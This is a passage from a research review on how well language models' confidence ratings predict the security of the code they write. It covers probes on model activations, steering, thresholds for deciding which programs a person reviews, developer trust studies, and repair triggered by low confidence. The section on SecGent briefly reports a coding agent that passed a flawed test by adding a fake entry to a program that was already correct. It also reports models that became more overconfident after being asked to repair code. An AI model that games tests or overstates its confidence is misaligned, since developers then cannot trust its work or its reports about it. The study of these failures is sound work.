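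The 14B model's result exaggerates the gap because the 40% figure counts replies with no usable answer as wrong, and about 27% of its replies had none. Roughly 55% of its usable answers were correct. A probe always produces an answer, so it can't lose points this way.

Yu and colleagues also trained each probe on about 50 to 150 labelled examples of a single weakness but gave the model only four, so some of the probes' advantage may come from the labels. With thousands of activations and so few examples, a probe can also pick up accidental patterns. Testing on held-out code guards against this, but less well if code from the same project appears in both the training and test sets. The paper doesn't report whether the split prevented this overlap.

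Including examples in the prompt made the information easier for a probe to extract, improving the probes by 3 to 11 points, but the 7B model's own answers stayed at chance.

These are small models from 2024, and newer models' answers may reflect more of the information in their activations. For instance, GPT-5.1's answers matched the engineers' on 85% of the programs in the comparison by Lunghi and colleagues. But outside researchers can't train probes on such models, because their developers don't release the activations.

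### Probes on the prompt

Sternfeld and colleagues tried to predict whether a program would be secure before the model wrote any of it. They took prompts from CWEval and changed one token at a time, making 18 variants for each token. Some variants changed one character, some changed three, and the rest replaced the whole token with a similar one. A typical prompt had 100 to 146 tokens, so each task had roughly 1,800 to 2,600 variants. CodeLlama-70B, DeepSeek-Coder-33B and Qwen3-Coder-30B each wrote a program for every variant, and CWEval's tests showed which programs worked and resisted attack.

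The probes used the activations at the last token of the prompt. Sternfeld and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of model, language and weakness if at least 10% of the variants changed the outcome. They tested each probe on the held-out 20% of variants.

The average AUROC was about 0.70. It was 0.753 for weaknesses where the program fails to check or clean outside input, and 0.674 for those where it uses an insecure setting, such as a weak encryption method. Individual weaknesses ranged from 0.86 for inputs that exhaust a computer's resources to 0.58 for weak DSA keys, with SQL injection at 0.78.

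They propose that a model determines the structure of a function early but determines individual settings only when it reaches them. Adding an input check usually changes the structure, while fixing a weak key may mean changing one number. Two exceptions fit this account. AES encryption counts as an insecure-setting weakness, but fixing it takes several statements, and its AUROC was 0.76. Fixing XPath injection changes only a query and its arguments, and the AUROC was 0.64, the lowest among the input weaknesses.

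The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.009). However, Sternfeld and colleagues sorted the weaknesses by hand, apparently after seeing the scores, which would make the p-value too small. As a better test, they suggest training probes on activations from partway through writing the code. If the explanation is right, these probes should predict insecure settings much better.

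Because each probe covers one task type in one language, differences between easy and hard tasks do not inflate its score. In that respect, its score is more impressive than the AUROC of 0.61 that Rahman and colleagues found for token probability across programs from many tasks. But the variants of one prompt are nearly identical, and the test variants damage the same words as many of the training variants. If damaging the word "folder" usually makes a model omit the check, the probe could learn to detect damage to that word, which would be useless for any other prompt.

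The probes also predicted a joint label, so a program that didn't work counted as a failure. Probes trained to predict only whether the program would work did about equally well. The signal could therefore mostly reflect whether the damaged prompt would confuse the model and have little to do with security. A probe trained only on working programs would avoid this problem.

Another reason not to treat these scores as a measure of knowledge is that the models wrote at temperature 0, where the prompt almost completely determines the program. The outcome was effectively fixed when the model finished reading the prompt, and anyone could find it by letting the model continue. A probe's score measures how easily a small classifier can predict that outcome from one layer, not whether the model has formed any view of the program's security.

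### Changing the activations

If researchers change the activations and the model's code becomes safer, the change must have affected something that the model uses when it writes. In *steering*, they add a fixed list of numbers v to the activations at each step:

h ← h + αv.

The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α reverses its direction. A simple choice for v is the average activation for secure examples minus the average for insecure ones.

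Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, calculated v from multiple-choice questions. Each question offered a secure and an insecure piece of code, and they varied which was labelled A and which B so that v would not simply represent the letter. They appended "A" or "B" to each question, recorded the activations in each case, and averaged the difference in activations between the secure and the insecure choice. About 50 questions were enough for a stable v.

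The secure and insecure choices separated clearly in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, but not in the early or late layers examined. The values of v for Python, C++ and Java were similar, so v probably represents more than patterns specific to one language.

Next, they used v to steer six models on 91 coding tasks. Unit tests checked whether the programs worked, and two scanners, CodeQL and Sonar, checked whether they were secure. These are the shares of programs that passed both:

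| | No steering | Towards secure | Towards insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 52.8% | 60.3% | 47.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 42.1% | 48.2% | 42.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.2% | 48.7% | 37.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7% | 52.9% | 50.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 33.0% | 34.9% | 31.6% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 45.5% | 46.4% | 42.2% |

Steering towards secure code raised the rate for all six models, and steering towards insecure code lowered it for four. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a database query by joining strings when steered towards insecure code, and used placeholders, as in a prepared statement, when steered towards secure code.

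On CWEval, which uses exploit tests, the gains were smaller, between 1.1 and 3.3 points for the four models tested. The published confidence intervals describe variation between repeated runs, so they don't cover the uncertainty from having so few tasks.

The results suggest that these models had some ability to write safer code that they weren't using. But v might also make a model more careful in general. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite gained the most, and its share of working programs also rose, from 80% to 84%. Wendlinger and colleagues calculated a similar direction for functional correctness and found that it overlapped more with the security direction in this model than in any other they compared. General carefulness can't explain the whole gain, though, because the share of the model's working programs that were secure also rose, from 60% to 65%.

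Yu and colleagues steered only when a probe predicted a vulnerability, and weakened the steering as the program got longer. They tried four ways of calculating v. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of programs that passed CodeQL rose from 76.8% to between 82.9% and 85.7%. For the 3B and 14B models, the best gains were only 1.2 and 0.7 percentage points.

The paper's abstract highlights gains of 8.9 points in security and 2.1 points on HumanEval, a test of functional correctness, for the 7B model, but these come from two different methods. The 8.9-point gain required a separate neural network trained on secure code, so it may partly reflect knowledge that the network added. The simpler methods still gained 6 to 7.5 points without it.

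Reversing the change should have made the code less secure, but with two of the four methods it made the 7B model's code more secure, raising the rate to 78.9% and 80.4%. Yu and colleagues added the corrections for all the weaknesses at once in this test, and they suspect that the corrections partly cancelled each other out. That could explain a weak effect, but it doesn't easily explain an improvement. Perhaps some of the gain comes from disturbing the model's usual way of writing, in either direction.

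### From activations to stated confidence

Wendlinger and colleagues say that models are "often aware" of vulnerabilities while writing them. To support this, they measured how closely the activations at each token matched their security direction. In their example, the strongest matches were in a function that hashed passwords securely, and the activations pointed the opposite way in a version that used MD5, an obsolete method. One example can't establish how often this happens. The activations might also reflect only the name "MD5", which tutorials often call insecure. To show that models are often aware, researchers would have to measure how often the activations point opposite to the security direction on both insecure and secure lines.

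Even a signal that passed this test might not affect the model's rating. Later layers may not use it, or the model may use it to generate the next line of code but not to produce the rating. The 7B model answered at chance while a probe on its activations was right 79% of the time, so a developer who asked that model about its code would have learned nothing from the answer.

None of the three studies of activations asked models how confident they were that their code was secure. An experiment could collect these ratings for a set of programs, train a probe on some of the tasks, and compare the AUROC of the ratings and the probe on the remaining tasks. It would also need to include a classifier trained only on the text for comparison. If the probe did better than both the ratings and the classifier, the activations would contain information about security that the ratings leave out.

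Researchers could test whether a model uses the security information found by a probe when it rates code. They could steer the model by changing its activations, and have it rate the same finished program with and without the change. If steering made the model write safer code but left its ratings the same, the information would affect how the model writes code but not how it rates it. Until someone finds a link to the ratings, a successful probe shows that researchers can extract information about security from a model, but not that the model can report it.

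## Using confidence to decide what to review or repair

The simplest use of a confidence score is to decide which programs a person should review before anyone deploys them. The best choice of programs depends on how much effort a review takes and how much harm a flaw would do.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let C be the cost of reviewing a program and L the average loss from shipping an insecure one. If c is the probability that the program is secure, shipping it without review has an expected loss of (1 − c)L. Assume for now that a review catches every flaw. The developer should then review the program when

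(1 − c)L > C, or equivalently c < 1 − C/L.

If a flaw costs five times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.8. Siddiq and colleagues also start counting false trust at 0.8, so their measure suits a team with roughly these costs.

In the invented set of 100 programs, the model rated 50 programs 0.9, and 30 of those were insecure. A developer who believed the rating would expect to lose 0.5C per program by skipping the review, which is less than C, and would ship all 50. The flaws would cost 30 × 5C = 150C, while reviewing the 50 programs would have cost 50C. For the whole set, the costs are:

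| | Cost of reviews | Loss from flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 345C | 345C |
| Review programs rated below 0.8 | 50C | 150C | 200C |
| Review everything | 100C | 0 | 100C |

Following the model's ratings leads to twice the loss of ignoring them and reviewing everything. Recalibration prevents the extra loss by lowering the scores to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, all below the threshold, so the developer reviews every program. But the developer would make the same decision knowing only that 31% of the programs are secure.

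Confidence scores can spare a developer some reviews only if they fall on both sides of the threshold. Suppose a flaw costs 1.5 times as much as a review, so that the threshold is 0.33. The developer could then skip the 50 programs with recalibrated scores of 0.4, lowering the total cost from 100C to 95C. The saving is small because the scores barely separate secure programs from insecure ones.

For many programs, L is far larger. If a leaked customer table costs a thousand times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.999, and a rating that high would be very hard to verify. Even if researchers found no flaw in 3,000 independent programs with that rating, the 95% upper limit on the insecure rate would still be about 0.1%. A benchmark with 100 tasks is far too small to provide this evidence, so a team with such risks has no good reason to skip a review because of a score.

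Reviewers also miss flaws. If a review catches a share d of them, it prevents an expected loss of (1 − c)dL, and the threshold becomes 1 − C/(dL). With d = 0.5 and L = 5C, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Reviewing the 50 programs rated 0.9 would then cost 50C and leave 15 flaws worth 75C, for a total of 125C. Shipping them unreviewed would cost 150C, so the review saves 25C, compared with 100C if it caught every flaw. And d may be lowest for the programs with the highest ratings, since tidy code that misleads the model could also mislead a person.

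### Reviewing with a fixed budget

A team with time for 20 reviews can review the 20 programs with the lowest scores, without choosing a threshold. Recalibrating the scores wouldn't change this list as long as it preserved their order. In the invented set, these are the programs rated 0.3, and 18 of them are insecure. A random choice of 20 would include about 14 insecure programs. Badly overconfident scores can therefore be useful if they rank programs well.

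Siddiq and colleagues recommend treating confidence as a relative signal for prioritising human review, not as grounds for deploying code. This is sensible, but without an AUROC for the ratings, we don't know whether it would have helped with the models they tested.

Ranking programs by confidence is not enough when a flaw would do much more harm in some programs than in others. Suppose a login function has a 0.9 chance of being secure and a flaw in it would cause a loss of 100C, while a report formatter has a 0.7 chance and a flaw would cause a loss of 10C. The expected losses are 10C and 3C, so the team should review the login function first, despite its higher score. Both this comparison and the decision about whether 20 reviews are enough require calibrated probabilities.

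A tool could also use confidence to withhold code. *Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes HonestCoder, a system that has a model write 20 programs for the same request. It compares the programs' text, syntax, data flow and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), then averages the similarities. If the average exceeds a threshold, the developer sees the code. Otherwise, the developer sees a message that the model can't solve the request. The researchers tested this only on functional correctness. A model that builds the customer query by string concatenation in all 20 programs would probably pass the threshold easily, despite the vulnerability.

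### How developers respond

These rules assume that developers review the code the score flags. The best-known experiment on developers' trust is now mostly of historical interest, because its assistant used OpenAI's early Codex model. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2022) gave 47 people short security-related tasks, such as adding a name and age to a SQL table. They assigned participants to groups at random, and after exclusions 33 had the assistant and 14 didn't. Everyone could search the web.

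The group with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often on four of the five tasks analysed, and its members were more likely to believe their code was secure. Only 15% of participants were professional programmers, so the result may not hold for experienced reviewers. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites another early experiment, by Sandoval and colleagues, in which people writing C with an assistant's suggestions introduced only 10% more security bugs than a control group. Perry and colleagues also found mixed effects on their own C task.

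More recent study participants distrust generated code, but that doesn't necessarily make them check it. In *Aware but Unprepared*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 61 students in a security course how much they trusted the security of such code, and 31 expressed distrust. The students then used an assistant that the researchers had secretly trained to suggest insecure code. In one task, it suggested encrypting data with ECB, an obsolete mode. In the other, it suggested running system commands with `shell=True`, which can allow command injection. The instructions didn't mention security.

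For the encryption task, 58 students submitted the insecure code, including 28 of the 31 who had expressed distrust, and 60 did so for the other task. The researchers counted flaws with scanners, and `shell=True` is dangerous only if an outsider can influence the command, so some of those 60 programs may have been harmless. The encryption result is still striking because most of the students had completed security coursework. Distrust may help, since all three students who avoided the encryption flaw had expressed it, but it seldom led to a fix here.

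Professionals report being stricter with code written by AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about how they review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. If they still have doubts at the end of a review, 19.4% said they block a change written by a person, while 43.9% said they block one written by AI. These are self-reports, and reviewers may act differently in practice. The paper also describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers judged code labelled as written by a human or by AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on whether they accepted the code, but they accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex.

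A confidence score can single out one program, unlike a label or general distrust. No published study appears to have shown developers a security score and measured whether their reviews improved. In the closest experiment, *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants saw AI reviews of real code changes with different amounts of explanation. The explanations significantly changed how much participants trusted the system and agreed with its recommendations. What a tool displays can therefore influence reviewers, so displaying an inflated score would be harmful.

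*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), a study in which practitioners helped design a review process, argues for directing reviewers to the parts of a change that need the most care. It suggests low trust where the model's internal confidence is low, and high trust where the code is simple and the tokens are probable. This could backfire for security, because the model may have been very sure of every token in a query built by unsafe string concatenation. Reviewers would then spend their time on an unusual but harmless line elsewhere.

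Researchers could settle much of this by giving developers the same programs with no score, the model's raw score or a recalibrated score, and counting the vulnerabilities they find per hour. The programs should include insecure ones with high scores, because a score that speeds up reviews may also lead developers to overlook these programs.

### Repair triggered by low confidence

Low confidence could also trigger a repair without involving a person. Siddiq and colleagues tested this on the 50 single-program tasks not used for recalibration, with 6,000 programs per model. Whenever a program's recalibrated security score was below 0.5, they returned the program and the original task to the model that wrote it and asked it to fix any vulnerabilities while preserving the program's function. They repeated this up to three times, stopping early if the score reached 0.5, and then ran all the tests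 again.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged programs that became secure | 1.02% | 0% | 2.39% |
| Working programs that broke | 69% | 7% | 70% |
| Programs that work, before and after | 29.5%, 12.4% | 59.0%, 54.7% | 15.4%, 6.6% |
| Joint label, before and after | 6.9%, 3.7% | 15.5%, 15.5% | 5.8%, 2.4% |
| Conditional secure rate, before and after | 23.3%, 30.2% | 26.2%, 28.3% | 37.5%, 36.3% |

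Repair roughly halved the share of GPT-4o-mini's and Qwen's programs that were both secure and working. Gemini's conditional secure rate, the share of working programs that are secure, rose by two points, although none of its flagged programs became secure. The rate rose only because repair broke some insecure programs, so they no longer counted as working.

The results don't establish that the score correctly identified risky programs, although the paper concludes that it did and that the problem was the models' inability to repair them. By the joint label, 93% of GPT-4o-mini's programs, 85% of Gemini's and 94% of Qwen's were insecure before repair, so a rule that flagged every program would have been right at those same rates.

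A useful score would also avoid flagging secure programs, but this one apparently flagged many. GPT-4o-mini's rate under the joint label fell from 6.88% to 3.73%, so at least 46% of its secure programs must have lost that label. Only flagged programs were rewritten, so the rule must have flagged at least 46% of the secure ones. For Qwen, the minimum is 58%.

The calibrator's score depended on both the model's confidence and counts of the 16 risky code patterns, which came from vulnerable code in the benchmark. A program containing `pickle` could therefore get a low score even if the model had rated it highly. To find out what the model's confidence contributed, researchers would need to compare the full calibrator with one that used only the pattern counts.

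The threshold of 0.5 was also far too high for repairs this unreliable. Let q be the chance that a repair turns a bad program into one that is both secure and working, and b the chance that it ruins a program that was already both. If these two outcomes matter equally, a repair helps on average when

(1 − c)q > cb, or equivalently c < q / (q + b).

With GPT-4o-mini's rates of 1.02% and 69%, the model should have rewritten only programs with less than about a 1.5% chance of being secure. For Qwen, the threshold is about 3.3%, and for Gemini no repair was worth attempting. Better calibration can't do much for a repair method like this. These results assume that secure programs broke as often as other working ones.

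The models also became more overconfident after the repairs. Qwen's ECE rose from 0.22 to 0.74 while its secure rate fell. Because so few of its programs were secure, nearly all of that error must be overconfidence, so Qwen's mean confidence rating must have risen from at most 0.27 to more than 0.7. This supports the suspicion that models rated their repository patches so highly partly because they had just been asked to fix something. It also undermines the rule for stopping early, since the calibrator was trained only on first attempts.

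### Replacing a function or adding a check

Some repairs require the model to replace an unsafe function, while others only require it to add a check. Python's `pickle`, for example, can run code hidden in the data it loads, so the usual fix is to switch to `json`, which reads only plain data. But to stop a program from opening files outside a folder, the model can keep the existing call and check the path first.

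Siddiq and colleagues found that none of the three models repaired any program in which an unsafe call had to be replaced. The models tended to keep the call and add superficial validation around it. These attempts broke all of GPT-4o-mini's working programs of this kind, 22% of Gemini's and 97% of Qwen's. When the fix was to add a check, GPT-4o-mini succeeded 1.4% of the time, Gemini 0% and Qwen 3.2%.

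The tests may account for some of these failures. Switching from `pickle` to `json` changes the data format, so a functional test that supplies data in the old format will fail even if the new program is sound. For tasks with such a test, no program could count as both secure and working.

The researchers therefore told the models that they could make breaking changes, such as replacing `pickle` with `json`. In the same prompt, they also said that the code was insecure and named the dangerous functions. They used this prompt for every program that needed a replacement, whatever its confidence score, so the experiment tests prompting rather than confidence.

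| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities removed, with permission | 35% | 42% | 0.4% |
| Working programs that broke, with permission | 55% | 29% | 100% |
| Vulnerabilities removed, with worked examples | 61% | 61% | 65% |
| Secure and working, with worked examples | 0.38% | 3.27% | 1.22% |

When models were allowed to make breaking changes, GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of programs that ended up both secure and working, at 4.62% (72 of 1,560). Those programs came from only 13 tasks, with 120 programs per task, so all 72 successes could have come from a single task.

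For the worked examples, the researchers added two pairs of vulnerable and secure programs to the prompt, chosen to match the type of weakness. This removed more vulnerabilities, but the figures don't account for whether the programs still worked. Only 1.9% of GPT-4o-mini's programs and 6.8% of Gemini's passed their functional tests afterwards. An attack on a broken program usually fails, so a vulnerability may count as removed only because the program no longer runs.

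However, some of the broken programs were nearly right. GPT-4o-mini's main failure was leaving out a line break that the test expected after "Greetings!". The benefit of the examples therefore lies between the two sets of figures. Asking the models to explain each flaw before fixing it made the results worse, and none of the programs it produced were both secure and working.

### Running tests instead of trusting a rating

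In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) surveyed the security of software that people create by describing it to an AI. They found that most defences rely on a model's judgement. SecGent, Al Mamun and Uddin's system, relies more on running the code and never prompts the model for its confidence.

For each task, SecGent works as follows:

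1. A language model imagines an insecure way to write the program. SecGent uses this description to search a catalogue of 944 weaknesses and selects the five most relevant.
2. Before any code exists, a testing agent writes one functional test and one security test, based on the task and these weaknesses. SecGent checks that the tests are well formed and then freezes them.
3. A coding agent writes the program. It sees the task and the weaknesses but not the tests.
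4. SecGent runs the tests. If the program fails, the coding agent sees the error messages and proposes a repair, up to twice.

A repair replaces the existing program only if it passes a test that the program failed and fails none that it passed. Write f and s for the functional and security results, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. SecGent keeps a repair with results f′ and s′ only if

f′ ≥ f, s′ ≥ s, and at least one of the two is strictly greater.

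In one example, a program writes a user's message to a log. It passes the functional test but lets through line breaks that an attacker could use to forge log entries, so its result is (1, 0). The repaired version replaces the line breaks with spaces and scores (1, 1), so SecGent keeps it. A repair that blocked the attack by writing nothing would score (0, 1), and SecGent would reject it. This rule is a way to lower b, the chance that a repair ruins a good program. Repair was so harmful in the previous experiment because b was high.

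The researchers judged the results with CWEval's own tests, which SecGent never saw. These are the shares of programs that were both functional and secure:

| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Mean of four open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 81.2% | 51.7% |
| SecGent without test feedback | 89.4% | about 70% |
| SecGent with test feedback | 92.1% | 71.6% |

Most of the improvement came from telling the models about relevant weaknesses. Test feedback added 2.7 points for Claude and about 2 for the others. Across all five models, SecGent kept 291 repairs. Of these, 71 made a program both functional and secure, and 11 left a program that had been both no longer so. In 66 of the 71 successes, the original program hadn't worked, so the tests mainly helped the models get programs working without losing security.

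A coding agent that can run its own code doesn't automatically get the same benefit. On 48 of the tasks, Claude Code with the same model produced programs that were both functional and secure 86.7% of the time when asked to check that the code worked. A general request for security raised this only to 87.9%, because more programs were secure but fewer worked. SecGent reached 93.3%.

SecGent's tests can be wrong. One test required a listing of a folder's contents to include the folder's own name, and the coding agent passed it by adding a fake entry to a previously correct program. Five of the 11 harmful repairs followed security tests that rewarded unsafe behavior, including one that expected ten bytes of content from a five-byte buffer. For about 14% of the programs, SecGent got no usable test results.

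The tests can also miss flaws. SecGent turns only one of the five weaknesses into a security test, so a program could pass and still be open to another kind of attack. The selected weaknesses included the one CWEval was testing for, or a closely related one, in 89% of tasks. The same model apparently writes both the code and the tests, so it may miss the same attack in both, although the catalogue reduces this risk. The tasks were single functions, and the method may work less well in a repository, where the testing agent would need information about how other files use the code.

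This process takes up to nine language model calls per program, compared with one extra call for a confidence rating. Under the review rule, the extra calls are worthwhile if they cost less than the losses they prevent. A team could also combine the two approaches by measuring how often programs that pass their generated tests are secure, and using that rate as the confidence score.

### A checklist for measuring security confidence

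Anyone running a study of security confidence, or deciding whether to believe one, can check the following:

- Each task has a secure reference program that passes every test, and an insecure one that passes only the functional tests.
- The researchers remove formatting problems before running the code, and report how many replies contained no usable program or no usable rating.
- The question to the model names the attacker and the harm, and asks for the same thing that the label records. If it says "assuming the code works", only working programs count.
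- The study reports the share of programs that work, the share that are secure and working, and the conditional secure rate.
- Someone has checked a sample of the labels by hand, at both high and low confidence, and has published the judge's error rates.
- The results include the mean confidence and the AUROC, as well as the Brier score of a constant forecast. An ECE comes with the number of programs in each bin.
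- False trust and high-confidence failure rates have the right denominators, and the study gives them at several thresholds.
- The researchers fit any recalibration on some tasks and test it on others. If the calibrator uses additional features of the code, they also report how well it does without the model's confidence.
- Error bars treat the task as the unit of observation. Claims about one type of weakness rest on many tasks of that type.
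- A study of repair counts the good programs it ruins, and compares the programs chosen by the score with programs chosen at random.
- A claim that scores help developers rests on an experiment in which developers saw them, with a control group that didn't.
- A recommended threshold comes with the costs behind it. A team whose flaws cost 100 times as much as a review needs a threshold of 0.99, so evidence about programs rated 0.8 won't tell it which reviews to skip.
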